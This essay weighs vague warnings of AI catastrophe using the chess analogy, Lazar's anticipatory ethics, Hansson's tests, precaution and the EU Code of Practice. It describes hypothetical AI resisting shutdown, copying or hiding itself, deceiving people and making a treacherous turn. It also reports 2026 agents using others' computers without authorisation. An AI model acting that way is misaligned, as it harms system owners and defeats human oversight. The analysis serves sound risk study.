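The companies building superhuman AI can't tell bystanders how it might harm them, because nobody knows. Some critics ask anyone who warns of the danger to explain exactly how an AI system would kill everybody, and if the answer is vague, they conclude that the danger is imaginary.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe can describe its path in outline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts. In the first, people use a very powerful AI as a weapon, or to help them make biological or chemical weapons. In the second, people lose control of the AI, which might copy itself, resist attempts to shut it down and attack infrastructure. These outlines won't satisfy a critic who wants to know which system will cause the catastrophe, by what steps and in which year.

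The best-known recent warning comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. The book includes a story about how the disaster might happen, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they offer it only as an example, since nobody can know for sure. This is sensible because every added detail makes the story less probable. They are much more confident about the outcome, and think superintelligent AI would beat humanity in a conflict as easily as modern programs beat the best human chess players.

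### The chess argument

Yudkowsky had already used chess this way in a 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two men's moves apart, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. This belief has definite content, because a draw or a win for Mr G would count against it.

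His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

Both predictions work because somebody chooses each step to reach a result. If roadworks close one street, the friend takes another and they still get to the airport. A commenter on the post pointed out that even a thermostat works this way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many guests you have.

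It can be unreasonable to demand the exact steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a beginner is about to play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and refuses to believe he will lose until somebody shows him the moves. Nobody can, partly because the program's moves will depend on his. If a friend suggested one way he might lose and he found a defence, he would lose in some other way.

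### Where chess is a poor guide

A chess program's goal is fixed and known. Yudkowsky himself says that he can predict the result of the game only because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. If you got into a car with an excellent driver who hadn't told you his destination, you could predict that he would reach it, but not that you would end up at the airport. So even if the chess argument shows that a superhuman AI would get what it wanted, it doesn't show that the AI would want anything that requires our deaths.

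Advocates fill this gap with a separate argument, which *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out in two parts. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with great intelligence, so a very clever system needn't care about people. The second is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and stopping anyone from changing its aims, would help a system achieve nearly any final goal. We can therefore expect a system to pursue these intermediate goals even if we don't know its final one.

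People might get in the way of such a system, or own things it could use. But a driver usually buys only the petrol he needs, and he pays for it. How much a superhuman AI would take depends on how ambitious its goals are and whether it cares about anything else, and we can't infer either of these from the chess argument. Häggström says this theory of AI motives hasn't been proven like a mathematical theorem, though he thinks it has withstood more than a decade of criticism.

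In chess, both players also start with equal forces and obey the same rules. A genius can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because skill beyond a certain point makes no difference in that game. In chess, a good club player who starts with an extra queen can beat a program that would win almost every ordinary game against him. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with control of the factories, the power stations and the armies. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the chess program AlphaZero to argue that superintelligence isn't omnipotence, while granting that AlphaZero could easily beat all the world's grandmasters working together.

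A chess program can only make legal moves, and the lack of such rules outside chess could also favour the AI. Häggström points out that an AI without robots could still act in the physical world by deceiving people into working for it. This gives a superhuman system more ways to win than we can list, and makes the result harder to predict than that of a chess game.

The greatest difference is that chess programs have a long record. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Stockfish has a rating of 3,545, and the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, has a rating of 2,839. Chess ratings come from past results, and the difference between two ratings gives a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The gap is 706 points. Under the standard formula, we divide it by 400 to get 1.765, and Carlsen's expected score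 is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^1.765) ≈ 0.017

or less than two points from a hundred games. The figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs, but nobody doubts who would win.

Before computers had a record of beating the best chess players, confidence that they would win would have been premature. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue could examine about 100 million positions a second, and Kasparov still beat it four points to two. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. No contest between a superhuman AI and humanity has taken place, so someone who doubts that the AI would win isn't ignoring past results in the way that a beginner who expects to beat Stockfish is ignoring thousands of games.

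The forecasters' record isn't encouraging. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes dramatic and confident beliefs about technology that he held at each stage of his career. This is a good reason not to take his word for anything. But as Shariatmadari adds, a serial doom-monger can still be right, so we have to examine the premises of his argument.

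### From "if" to "then"

In his 2007 paper *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised how ethicists argued about nanotechnology. This is the engineering of matter on a scale of millionths of a millimetre, which some enthusiasts expected to transform human bodies and minds. He complained that a typical argument began by supposing that something might become possible, and ended by treating it as a fact whose consequences people must deal with now. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). He also regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, which people waste if they direct it at machines that may never exist.

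People can easily make the same mistake with AI. Even if a machine that could keep improving its own intelligence could escape our control, it wouldn't follow that we have to stop it now. The argument needs another premise, such as that this kind of machine is reasonably likely, or that preparing for it would take very few resources.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued against critics of speculative ethics in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), saying that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would go ahead without ethical guidance. What deserves attention depends on what we value as well as on what is likely. For example, a head teacher is right to hold a fire drill even if she is nearly certain that her school won't burn down this year.

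A fire drill takes only ten minutes, though, so Roache's reply is strongest when speculation takes little time or effort. A philosopher can justify spending a month thinking about superhuman AI with little evidence that anyone will build it, but a government needs much more evidence to justify closing down an industry than the fact that a disaster is conceivable.

### Lazar's conditional warnings

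In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar tries to speculate responsibly. Anticipatory ethics means looking for a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design.

Lazar admits that people have often done this badly. Writers have predicted that the internet would trap everybody in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. He thinks they inferred the social effects from the technology alone and forgot about laws, institutions and the ways people adapt. He makes the same complaint about much of the writing on extinction. Some authors hold that we can know a superintelligent AI will end human life without knowing anything about the world it arrives in. The chess argument can lead people to this view,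 because a novice can predict that he will lose without knowing what room he will play in.

Lazar still doesn't want ethicists to wait for the harm. He gives four conditions under which they should look ahead:

- The technology is progressing fast.
- Discoveries may reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
- The best and worst possible outcomes are very far apart.
- People can do something beforehand to influence which outcome they get.

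He thinks AI clearly meets the first, third and fourth. The second is more doubtful because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations often adopt new technology slowly. Lazar answers that companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update.

Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and suggested ways to prevent it. Lazar thinks this is why the harm has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared, although the warnings didn't protect the Dutch parents whose foreign nationality counted against them. He may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the researchers had exaggerated. To tell the difference, we would have to compare organisations that followed their advice with similar ones that didn't.

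Lazar tries to avoid the old mistakes by making conditional claims about particular hazards instead of overall predictions. Similarly, a road engineer might say that a car taking a certain bend at 60 miles an hour on ice would probably skid. Her claim is a good reason to put up a sign, even though she isn't predicting a crash.

Lazar applies this to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks without direct supervision. Lazar doesn't try to predict whether they will remain unreliable for years, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or do much better than any person. But a few large companies already control the platforms most people use, so if capable agents arrive, they will probably concentrate power further. Somebody who accepts this can start designing agents that answer to their users rather than to the platforms, without knowing how good agents will become.

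This method avoids Nordmann's complaint because Lazar always keeps the warning conditional. It is less useful to an official with a limited budget, who may accept ten conditional warnings about different hazards but can't choose between them without some idea of how likely each condition is.

### The technological horizon

Conditional claims can be absurd too. "If a machine could read minds from orbit, it would endanger privacy" is true, but nobody needs to act on it. Lazar therefore limits himself to what he calls the technological horizon, the futures we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI and society. The imagined system has to be a plausible extension of existing ones, and the institutions around it have to stay roughly as they are. If a writer can change both freely, almost anything could happen in the story, and nobody can do much to influence the machine in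 it.

Lazar then asks whether transformative AI is inside this horizon, meaning AI that quickly and radically changes almost every part of society and whose abilities are too new for anyone to foresee in detail. The answer depends on whether such systems will be relevantly similar to the ones we have now, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does today when they arrive. Lazar answers yes to both. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, probably built by the companies that now lead the field. He says that someone who answers no should conclude that the ethics of transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

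For those who say yes, he describes three approaches, from the most cautious to the most ambitious.

1. **Examine the future that a company says it wants.** A laboratory might promise a superintelligence that is safe and does what people intend. If it has no plan for keeping that system under democratic control, it is endangering democracy even if it keeps its promise. The critic needn't predict anything, because the company has supplied the prediction.
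2. **Find out which of our assumptions would fail.** Political theories take for granted that people have roughly equal abilities, can hurt each other and need each other. A software agent might split into copies or merge with another agent. "One person, one vote" would be hard to apply to somebody who could become a thousand voters before lunch.
3. **Develop a moral or political theory for the new world.** Lazar thinks this is the riskiest approach. Anyone who tries it should explain how the present could turn into that world step by step, rather than just describing life ten years after the change.

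Lazar's two answers may not support as much foresight as he hopes. He recalls that in 2022 many people thought real competence in language would require a machine with general human-level intelligence. Language models then improved far faster than they expected, although later models had similar designs to earlier ones. Similar design is therefore a weak guide to a system's future abilities. If AI changes society as quickly as Lazar's definition implies, the second answer could be right when the first such system appears but wrong a year later.

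The horizon does help divide a warning about extinction into parts. Present systems already have some of the relevant abilities, so we can use them to study how an agent might get access to computers it shouldn't use, or how it behaves when someone tries to correct it. We can't use them in the same way to study how a mind far beyond ours would defeat every government on Earth.

### Growing concern and shrinking evidence

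The American philosopher David Thorstad objects that concern about existential risk has moved towards dangers that are harder to examine. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) fit this description. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 1,000 from climate change, one in 30 from an engineered pandemic and one in ten from AI that doesn't share our aims. His figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids and comets, yet nobody can examine superhuman AI the way astronomers count asteroids and calculate their orbits.

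One explanation for the pattern is that people exaggerate dangers nobody can check. If researchers find that one danger is smaller than they thought, people inclined to worry can move on to another. But the pattern could also be reasonable. We know that asteroids rarely threaten humanity because people have survived for about 300,000 years, and we have no such evidence about machines that don't exist yet. The most dangerous technologies might also be the newest, which are the ones we know least about. We can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right. Either way, a high estimate for AI deserves less trust than a low one for asteroids, because one more discovery could change the AI estimate a great deal.

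Thorstad has also directly attacked the premise, common to many warnings, that once AI can improve itself, its intelligence will grow faster and faster. He argues that hardware is improving more slowly than it used to, new ideas take more and more research to find, and any kind of growth eventually meets physical limits. In a passage that Bareis and colleagues quote, he says that such extraordinary claims need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the same demand of Yudkowsky and Soares, and finds only thought experiments. Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denying that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligent AI.

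None of these sceptics needs to know how an AI would kill people. If Newport is right, people will never face an AI that outmatches them as Stockfish outmatches a beginner, because nobody can build one.

### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what writers on existential risk from AI take for granted. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 articles. After removing duplicates and articles that hardly dealt with the subject, they had 81 to read.

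Many of these papers compare AI with people as if the two were competitors, and treat success at games and tests as evidence of general ability. Many also say that AI will get out of control when it becomes conscious or self-aware, without showing how it could. Probabilities are very common. One author proposes that society should accept a total risk of no more than 5 percent. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look like measurements. They were most struck that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI development depends on, so AI seems to advance by itself.

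They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. They also suggest that readers ask whether an author moves from AI to superintelligence without saying how one leads to the other, assumes that progress will keep accelerating, or has a financial or political interest in alarming people.

Asking about consciousness rules out many bad arguments but doesn't affect the best ones. The chess engine Stockfish wins without being aware of anything, and Häggström's version of the case depends on abilities and goals, not feelings.

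The omission of chips and power stations is more serious. If a superhuman system needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, people will know where it is and may be able to disconnect it. But there may still be enough electricity even if a paper doesn't mention it. Bareis and colleagues show that the papers leave their assumptions unsupported, not that the assumptions are false. Their sample also excludes the books, blog posts and reports in which much of this debate takes place, and they acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere too.

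### Three replies to the warning

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat the sceptics' arguments the same way. They take three objections common in newspapers and interviews, write each as premises and a conclusion, and look for the weakest premise. Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this issue, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

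The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, though they allow that some distraction is possible. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines supports their finding. Severe distraction would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it wouldn't make extinction less likely.

The second objection is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as greed, carelessness and malice. On this view, we already have good reasons to guard against these weaknesses, so nobody needs to study superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an engineer may have to study the extreme cases to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. They also point out that the objection can become empty. Suppose several research teams each publish something harmless, and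 somebody combines the results into something dangerous. If we call that carelessness too, then every accident with any technology is due to human weakness, and the advice to reduce human weakness doesn't help us decide what to do.

The third objection is the most important here, because it treats the missing path as a reason to doubt the warning. It holds that before an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy and let it near dangerous weapons, and that they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

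Swoboda and colleagues think that the later opportunities to stop a superintelligent system are unreliable, because it could earn money on the financial markets, break into military networks, hide copies of itself and make itself so useful that switching it off would cause chaos. Stopping before anyone builds it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined in.

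Their reply about the later opportunities repeats the chess argument. They define a superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly everything, and infer that it would find a way round whatever people did. A sceptic who thinks the world is more like noughts and crosses, or that humanity starts with an extra queen, has no reason to accept that inference. Their point about the earlier opportunity is stronger because it depends on how companies and governments behave, which we can observe. But companies' refusal to pause in 2023 doesn't show what they would do if they had better evidence of danger.

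### What happened in 2026

In 2026, leading developers' AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorisation. Until then, this step in the warning had mostly been a thought experiment or staged by researchers in a laboratory. It can now be described plainly, since a company gave an agent a task and the agent used other people's computers without their permission. An ethicist can easily assign the three roles, because the company made the decisions and stood to gain, while the owners of the computers were exposed to the risk and had no say.

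These events also show that AI agents can go beyond what their developers authorised and that developers cannot always confine them. Regulators can now ask, as they would after a chemical leak, who should pay for the damage and how developers should isolate their tests.

Cases in which an AI agent exceeds its authority or breaks into a computer do not prove the claim about extinction. An agent can exceed its authority because it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, without any lasting aim of its own or hostility to people. Breaking into a computer also takes far less capability than defeating everyone who tries to stop you.

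How far the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose she thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would eventually escape human control for good. (All these figures are invented.) She might have thought that such incidents had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if it would, and a 60 percent chance even if it wouldn't, because new software often misbehaves. Her estimate should then rise to

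(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent. But if she had been sure that safe technology would hardly ever behave like this, and had put the second figure at 10 percent instead of 60, her estimate should rise to 50 percent. The same news should hardly trouble a sceptic who always expected accidents, and should trouble one who said there would be none. It is too late to choose the figures once the news is out, and so it helps if people on both sides write down what they expect.

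### Tests for an unspecific warning

A warning can leave out the path to catastrophe and still give other people enough to examine. The person giving it should state her premises, as Häggström does. He claims that people can build machines far superior to us in the abilities needed to take over the world, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such a machine may have goals that conflict with ours unless somebody prevents it. To conclude that we would go extinct, we also have to assume that people couldn't stop the machine. "AI is an alien force that will devour us" fails because it has no premises that anyone could question.

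Second, the warning should imply something we can observe before the catastrophe. Third, whoever gives it should say what would make them withdraw it. The signs below suggest how someone might test each part of Häggström's case, though he doesn't supply them.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can far surpass people in the relevant abilities | AI systems beat teams of experts at long and varied tasks in the real world | Progress stops well short of this for many years, despite heavy spending |
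| This could happen soon | AI systems do more and more AI research unaided, and progress speeds up | Research keeps getting slower and more expensive, even with AI's help |
| Their goals may conflict with ours | Systems break rules that they can state correctly, and do so more as they become more able | Independent testers can find and remove unwanted goals, even in the most able systems |
| People couldn't stop them | Systems stay out of control despite determined efforts to shut them down | Defenders repeatedly contain very able systems in realistic exercises |

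These signs aren't equally strong. Good results in an exercise with today's systems would be weak evidence about a much more capable system, just as Kasparov's victory over Deep Blue in 1996 was weak evidence about their 1997 rematch.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" poses a more awkward difficulty. A system with dangerous goals might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win. Anyone who therefore counts bad behaviour as evidence for the warning, but refuses to count good behaviour against it, has made the warning impossible to refute, and bad behaviour should no longer count as support for it either.

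Researchers can partly get round this by training a system to conceal a goal and then asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. If the colleagues nearly always succeed, good behaviour in other systems becomes better evidence of good intentions, but if they usually fail, a spotless record is very weak evidence. Somebody who believes in the treacherous turn can therefore say in advance what success rate would reassure her, though a system that had learned to hide its own goal might be harder to catch than one that people had trained to hide a goal.

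Reassurances have to pass the same tests. "Someone would notice and turn it off" assumes that someone is watching, can see the problem and is able to act. A company could check some of these assumptions this year by holding a drill.

Yudkowsky's old prediction about nanotechnology does well on the third test because it had a date, and in 2011 anybody could see that it was false. A warning that disaster will come "if we continue on this path" has no date, so a person could repeat it for fifty years without being proved wrong. She could make it testable without naming the year in which the world will end. For example, she could say what she expects AI systems to be doing by 2031 that they can't do now, which of her four premises that would support, and how much she would lower her estimate if it hadn't happened.

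## How can a decision be made while the description is incomplete?

A government can't wait until 2031 to see whose predictions about AI come true, because companies are building the systems now. Conventional risk analysis won't help much either since, as Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, it presupposes that somebody has already identified the risks.

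### Mere possibility arguments

People often argue that we should stop building AI because it could wipe us out, or that we should hurry because it could cure dementia. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls such arguments mere possibility arguments, because they rest only on the possibility that an action will lead to something very bad or very good.

An argument that an action could conceivably lead to disaster is not enough on its own, because anyone can invent as many such arguments as they like. Posting a letter could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, but so could not posting it. If every conceivable disaster counted against an action, we could neither act nor refrain from acting.

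Sometimes, though, a bare possibility is enough to settle a decision. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a new pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, since he would give up only a joke. Hansson's other example is a tiny device that carries a drug to the organ that needs it. The device could turn out to be poisonous after years of use, but it could also cure diseases better than present treatments, so the possibility of poisoning doesn't settle whether anyone should develop it.

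Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack each other, but they could also use them to spy, and better intelligence might prevent a war. In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do that, including any funded in place of nanotechnology.

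Claimed benefits have to pass the same tests as claimed risks. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. Similarly, the claim that superhuman AI could cure dementia is a reason to fund dementia research, but it is a reason to build superhuman AI only if somebody explains why less powerful AI, or a laboratory without AI, would probably fail to find a cure.

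In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) made the tests part of a longer procedure. People first collect possibilities that point in different directions. Scientists then refute some and make others more specific. The analyst applies both tests to those that were not refuted, then judges how serious the remaining possibilities are. Finally, she looks for a decision that people could defend in retrospect.

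### Hansson's criteria and superhuman AI

Hansson argues that an unspecific danger deserves weight if it is more plausible under one option than under the others. He considers it more serious if it comes from something novel, if nothing limits its effects in space or time, and if it involves interfering with a complex system in balance. He was writing about new technologies in general, but we can apply the same criteria to AI systems more capable than people.

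A superhuman AI system might kill everyone, but we might also die without one, from something it would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. These risks don't look symmetrical, because AI could also help someone engineer a pandemic, and we can prepare for one with vaccines and better ventilation, which don't require a superhuman system. People who expect less from vaccines could reasonably disagree.

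AI companies often argue that if they stopped, a competitor would build the system anyway. This argument has some force for a single company, but very little for governments acting together, because they could stop the competitor too.

Novelty matters because a new risk has no long record that could show the fear is unfounded. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people worried that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. No comparable record exists for machines more capable than people. Present AI systems provide some evidence, but they provide less the further an imagined system is beyond foreseeable technology.

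Damage from a boiler explosion is usually confined to one property, but software can spread to computers on every continent within hours and extinction would be permanent, so superhuman AI clearly meets the criterion about limits. It would also interfere with complex systems such as labour markets and elections, though unlike a rainforest, these contain people who can notice that something is going wrong and try to correct it.

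The internet would have met most of these criteria in 1995, and hardly anyone now wishes governments had banned it. The criteria are therefore a way to choose which possibilities to investigate first. Hansson gives no rule for turning them into a score, or for deciding how high a score would justify a ban.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Most effects of a large decision are so remote that we can't say whether they count for or against it. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany in 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman uses the story to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If consequences determine whether the bandit acted rightly, he had no idea whether he did,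 because he could foresee almost none of them.

One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Killing her might equally have prevented the birth of someone who would have stopped an even worse war. He can therefore ignore both possibilities and consider the frightened woman in front of him. Lenman doubts that we may treat two possibilities as equally likely just because we know nothing about either.

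In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases. Helping an old lady across the road may delay a driver by a few seconds and so affect which child he conceives that night, but walking on might also have affected that. We have no more reason to expect the birth of a tyrant if you help than if you don't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks we can safely ignore such effects.

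Hilary Greaves thinks we can't ignore an action's long-term effects if we have real evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. She calls this complex cluelessness. For instance, a charity that saves children from malaria affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes later generations better off and that it makes them worse off.

Many decisions about AI are like this. Suppose that a researcher discovers how to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. If she publishes, there may be fewer accidents, but the systems will also be more useful, so companies may build stronger ones before they are ready. These effects work in different ways, and she has evidence for both, so she can't treat them like heads and tails. Say that the good outcome is worth +10 and the bad one −8, and that she can put the probability of the good one only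 somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. (These figures are invented.) The expected value of publishing is then somewhere between

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6

and

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

Some philosophers would say she may do either. Others would tell her to settle on one probability, however arbitrary it seems. In practice she may have a better option, such as delaying publication for three months to find out how much her discovery would speed companies up. But saying that the effects of superhuman AI "could go either way" and therefore cancel out treats complex cluelessness as if it were simple.

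### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

If we can't weigh the possibilities, we could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this maximin. It is absurd as a general rule. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job nearby and a much better one in Chicago, which she can accept only if she flies there. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin would stay in New York.

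In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to situations that meet four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls.

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they can hardly accept.
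- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The New Yorker's choice doesn't meet these conditions, because she can look up how often planes crash and she cares a great deal about the better job.

Nobody has reliable probabilities for a catastrophe from superhuman AI, and few people would find extinction acceptable. The dispute is mostly about Gardiner's other two conditions, that the benefits can wait and that the danger is realistic. The dying woman who hopes for a cure can't wait, though a healthy person might. People who think superhuman AI is a fairy tale deny that its dangers are realistic. The principle can't settle whether they are right, since we have to decide what is realistic before we can use it. But two people who agree that both conditions are met could use it to reach a decision, even if one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 30.

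The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle would forbid both action and inaction. If a government bans nuclear power to prevent accidents, people may die from coal smoke instead, so the principle would forbid both the ban and the power stations. A ban on superhuman AI could likewise lead to the deaths of people whom the AI would have cured.

This is a good objection to the slogan "better safe than sorry", but Gardiner's version largely escapes it. Someone who applies maximin compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of not acting, and one is usually less bad. If we delay, it is terrible that people go on dying of dementia, but the survivors can keep looking for a cure. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency requirement that you may not use a version of the principle to justify a precaution that the same version would forbid.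 The reply fails if both options could realistically end in the same catastrophe. If only superhuman AI could save humanity from an engineered pandemic, maximin would give a tie, and we would have to decide in some other way.

Caution also affects how much evidence an official should wait for. Hansson notes that scientists rightly demand strong proof before they accept a claim, because otherwise they would waste years on false leads. But it would be irresponsible for an official to ignore every suspicion about a chemical until its dangers were in the textbooks. Hansson thinks officials should act on weaker evidence, while letting scientists judge how good that evidence is.

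### Technology as a social experiment

We can also find out what a technology does by using it carefully. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why nobody made Apple test the effects of the iPhone before selling it, although we would have insisted on ten years of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that releasing a new technology is already an experiment on society, so we should run that experiment responsibly. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, which excludes a new bridge of a familiar design. Nuclear power is partly experimental because, although engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years, they have very little experience of storing waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

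Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is so much a part of daily life that they can hardly change it. Most ethicists have tried to escape the dilemma by predicting effects earlier. Van de Poel thinks surprises will happen anyway, and that prediction draws attention to thrilling but improbable stories. One is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who thought of it, admitted that it wasn't very likely.

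Van de Poel would rather introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and keep adjusting it. This resembles what Karl Popper recommended for politics, which was to try reforms in a limited part of society and learn from the mistakes. Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for such experiments from the principles that govern medical research on people. They fall into four groups:

- To prevent harm, the organisers first check that they couldn't learn the same things more safely. They contain the risks, monitor the effects, expand slowly and avoid locking people in, and they are able and willing to stop.
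- To do good, they need a reasonable expectation of social benefits, and everyone has to know who is responsible for what.
- To respect people's autonomy, they tell people about the experiment and let them influence it or leave it. A democratically legitimate body has to approve it.
- To be fair, they share the risks and benefits justly, protect vulnerable people, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

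He doesn't require everyone's consent, partly because that would give each person a veto. Approval by a legitimate body partly makes up for the lack of unanimous consent, though people who voted against the experiment would still be subject to it.

By these standards, companies have run a poor experiment with companion chatbots. Millions of people were using them before any public body had approved the experiment or researchers had agreed on what to monitor. The standards would not have been hard to meet. For example, a company could have started in one city and compared residents' friendships there with those in a similar city.

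### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Nobody could test this on a small part of the atmosphere first, so Hans Bethe and others did the calculations and concluded that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread. They could do this because Teller's worry was specific enough to calculate. We also can't safely test whether an AI system would escape human control, but we have no similar equation that could rule out the danger.

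Small steps still help with errors that people can repair. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI proposed new training safeguards after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI learned something from a serious but survivable failure, although Hugging Face had not agreed to take that risk.

But a developer can't be sure how large a step she is taking. If a system's abilities jump unexpectedly, or if it makes a treacherous turn, she could see reassuring results and then a failure that nobody can repair. Van de Poel's conditions would forbid such an experiment, because the organisers must be able to stop it and to compensate the people it harms, and they can't compensate people who have died. The organisers would have to provide other evidence of safety before taking the step.

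### Risk scenarios under the EU Code

Regulators can require the people who build a system to describe its dangers. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they are doing so by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the experts who led the drafting.

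A company that signs the safety chapter promises to take these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It lists the risks that the model could pose. According to ALLAI (2025), the list has to consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.
2. It adds four risks that every signatory must examine. CSET gives these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
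3. It writes scenarios for each risk, showing how that risk could arise in the real world.
4. It analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and assesses them again.

Loss of control is on the compulsory list, so a company can't dismiss it on the grounds that nobody has explained how it would happen. The company has to write the explanation itself, which is sensible because the developers know more about their model than anyone else does.

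Signatories also have a reason to write undemanding scenarios. They have to produce an "appropriate" number of them in appropriate detail, which leaves a lot to their judgement. A company could also mistake the probability of its own scenarios for the probability of losing control, which is higher. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, signatories have met to discuss how to forecast future abilities and identify manipulation scenarios.

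Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that they can't yet assess fully for lack of data. They conclude from it that they should extrapolate from trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This is much weaker than Gardiner's principle, because it concerns which risks to list and not whether to stop.

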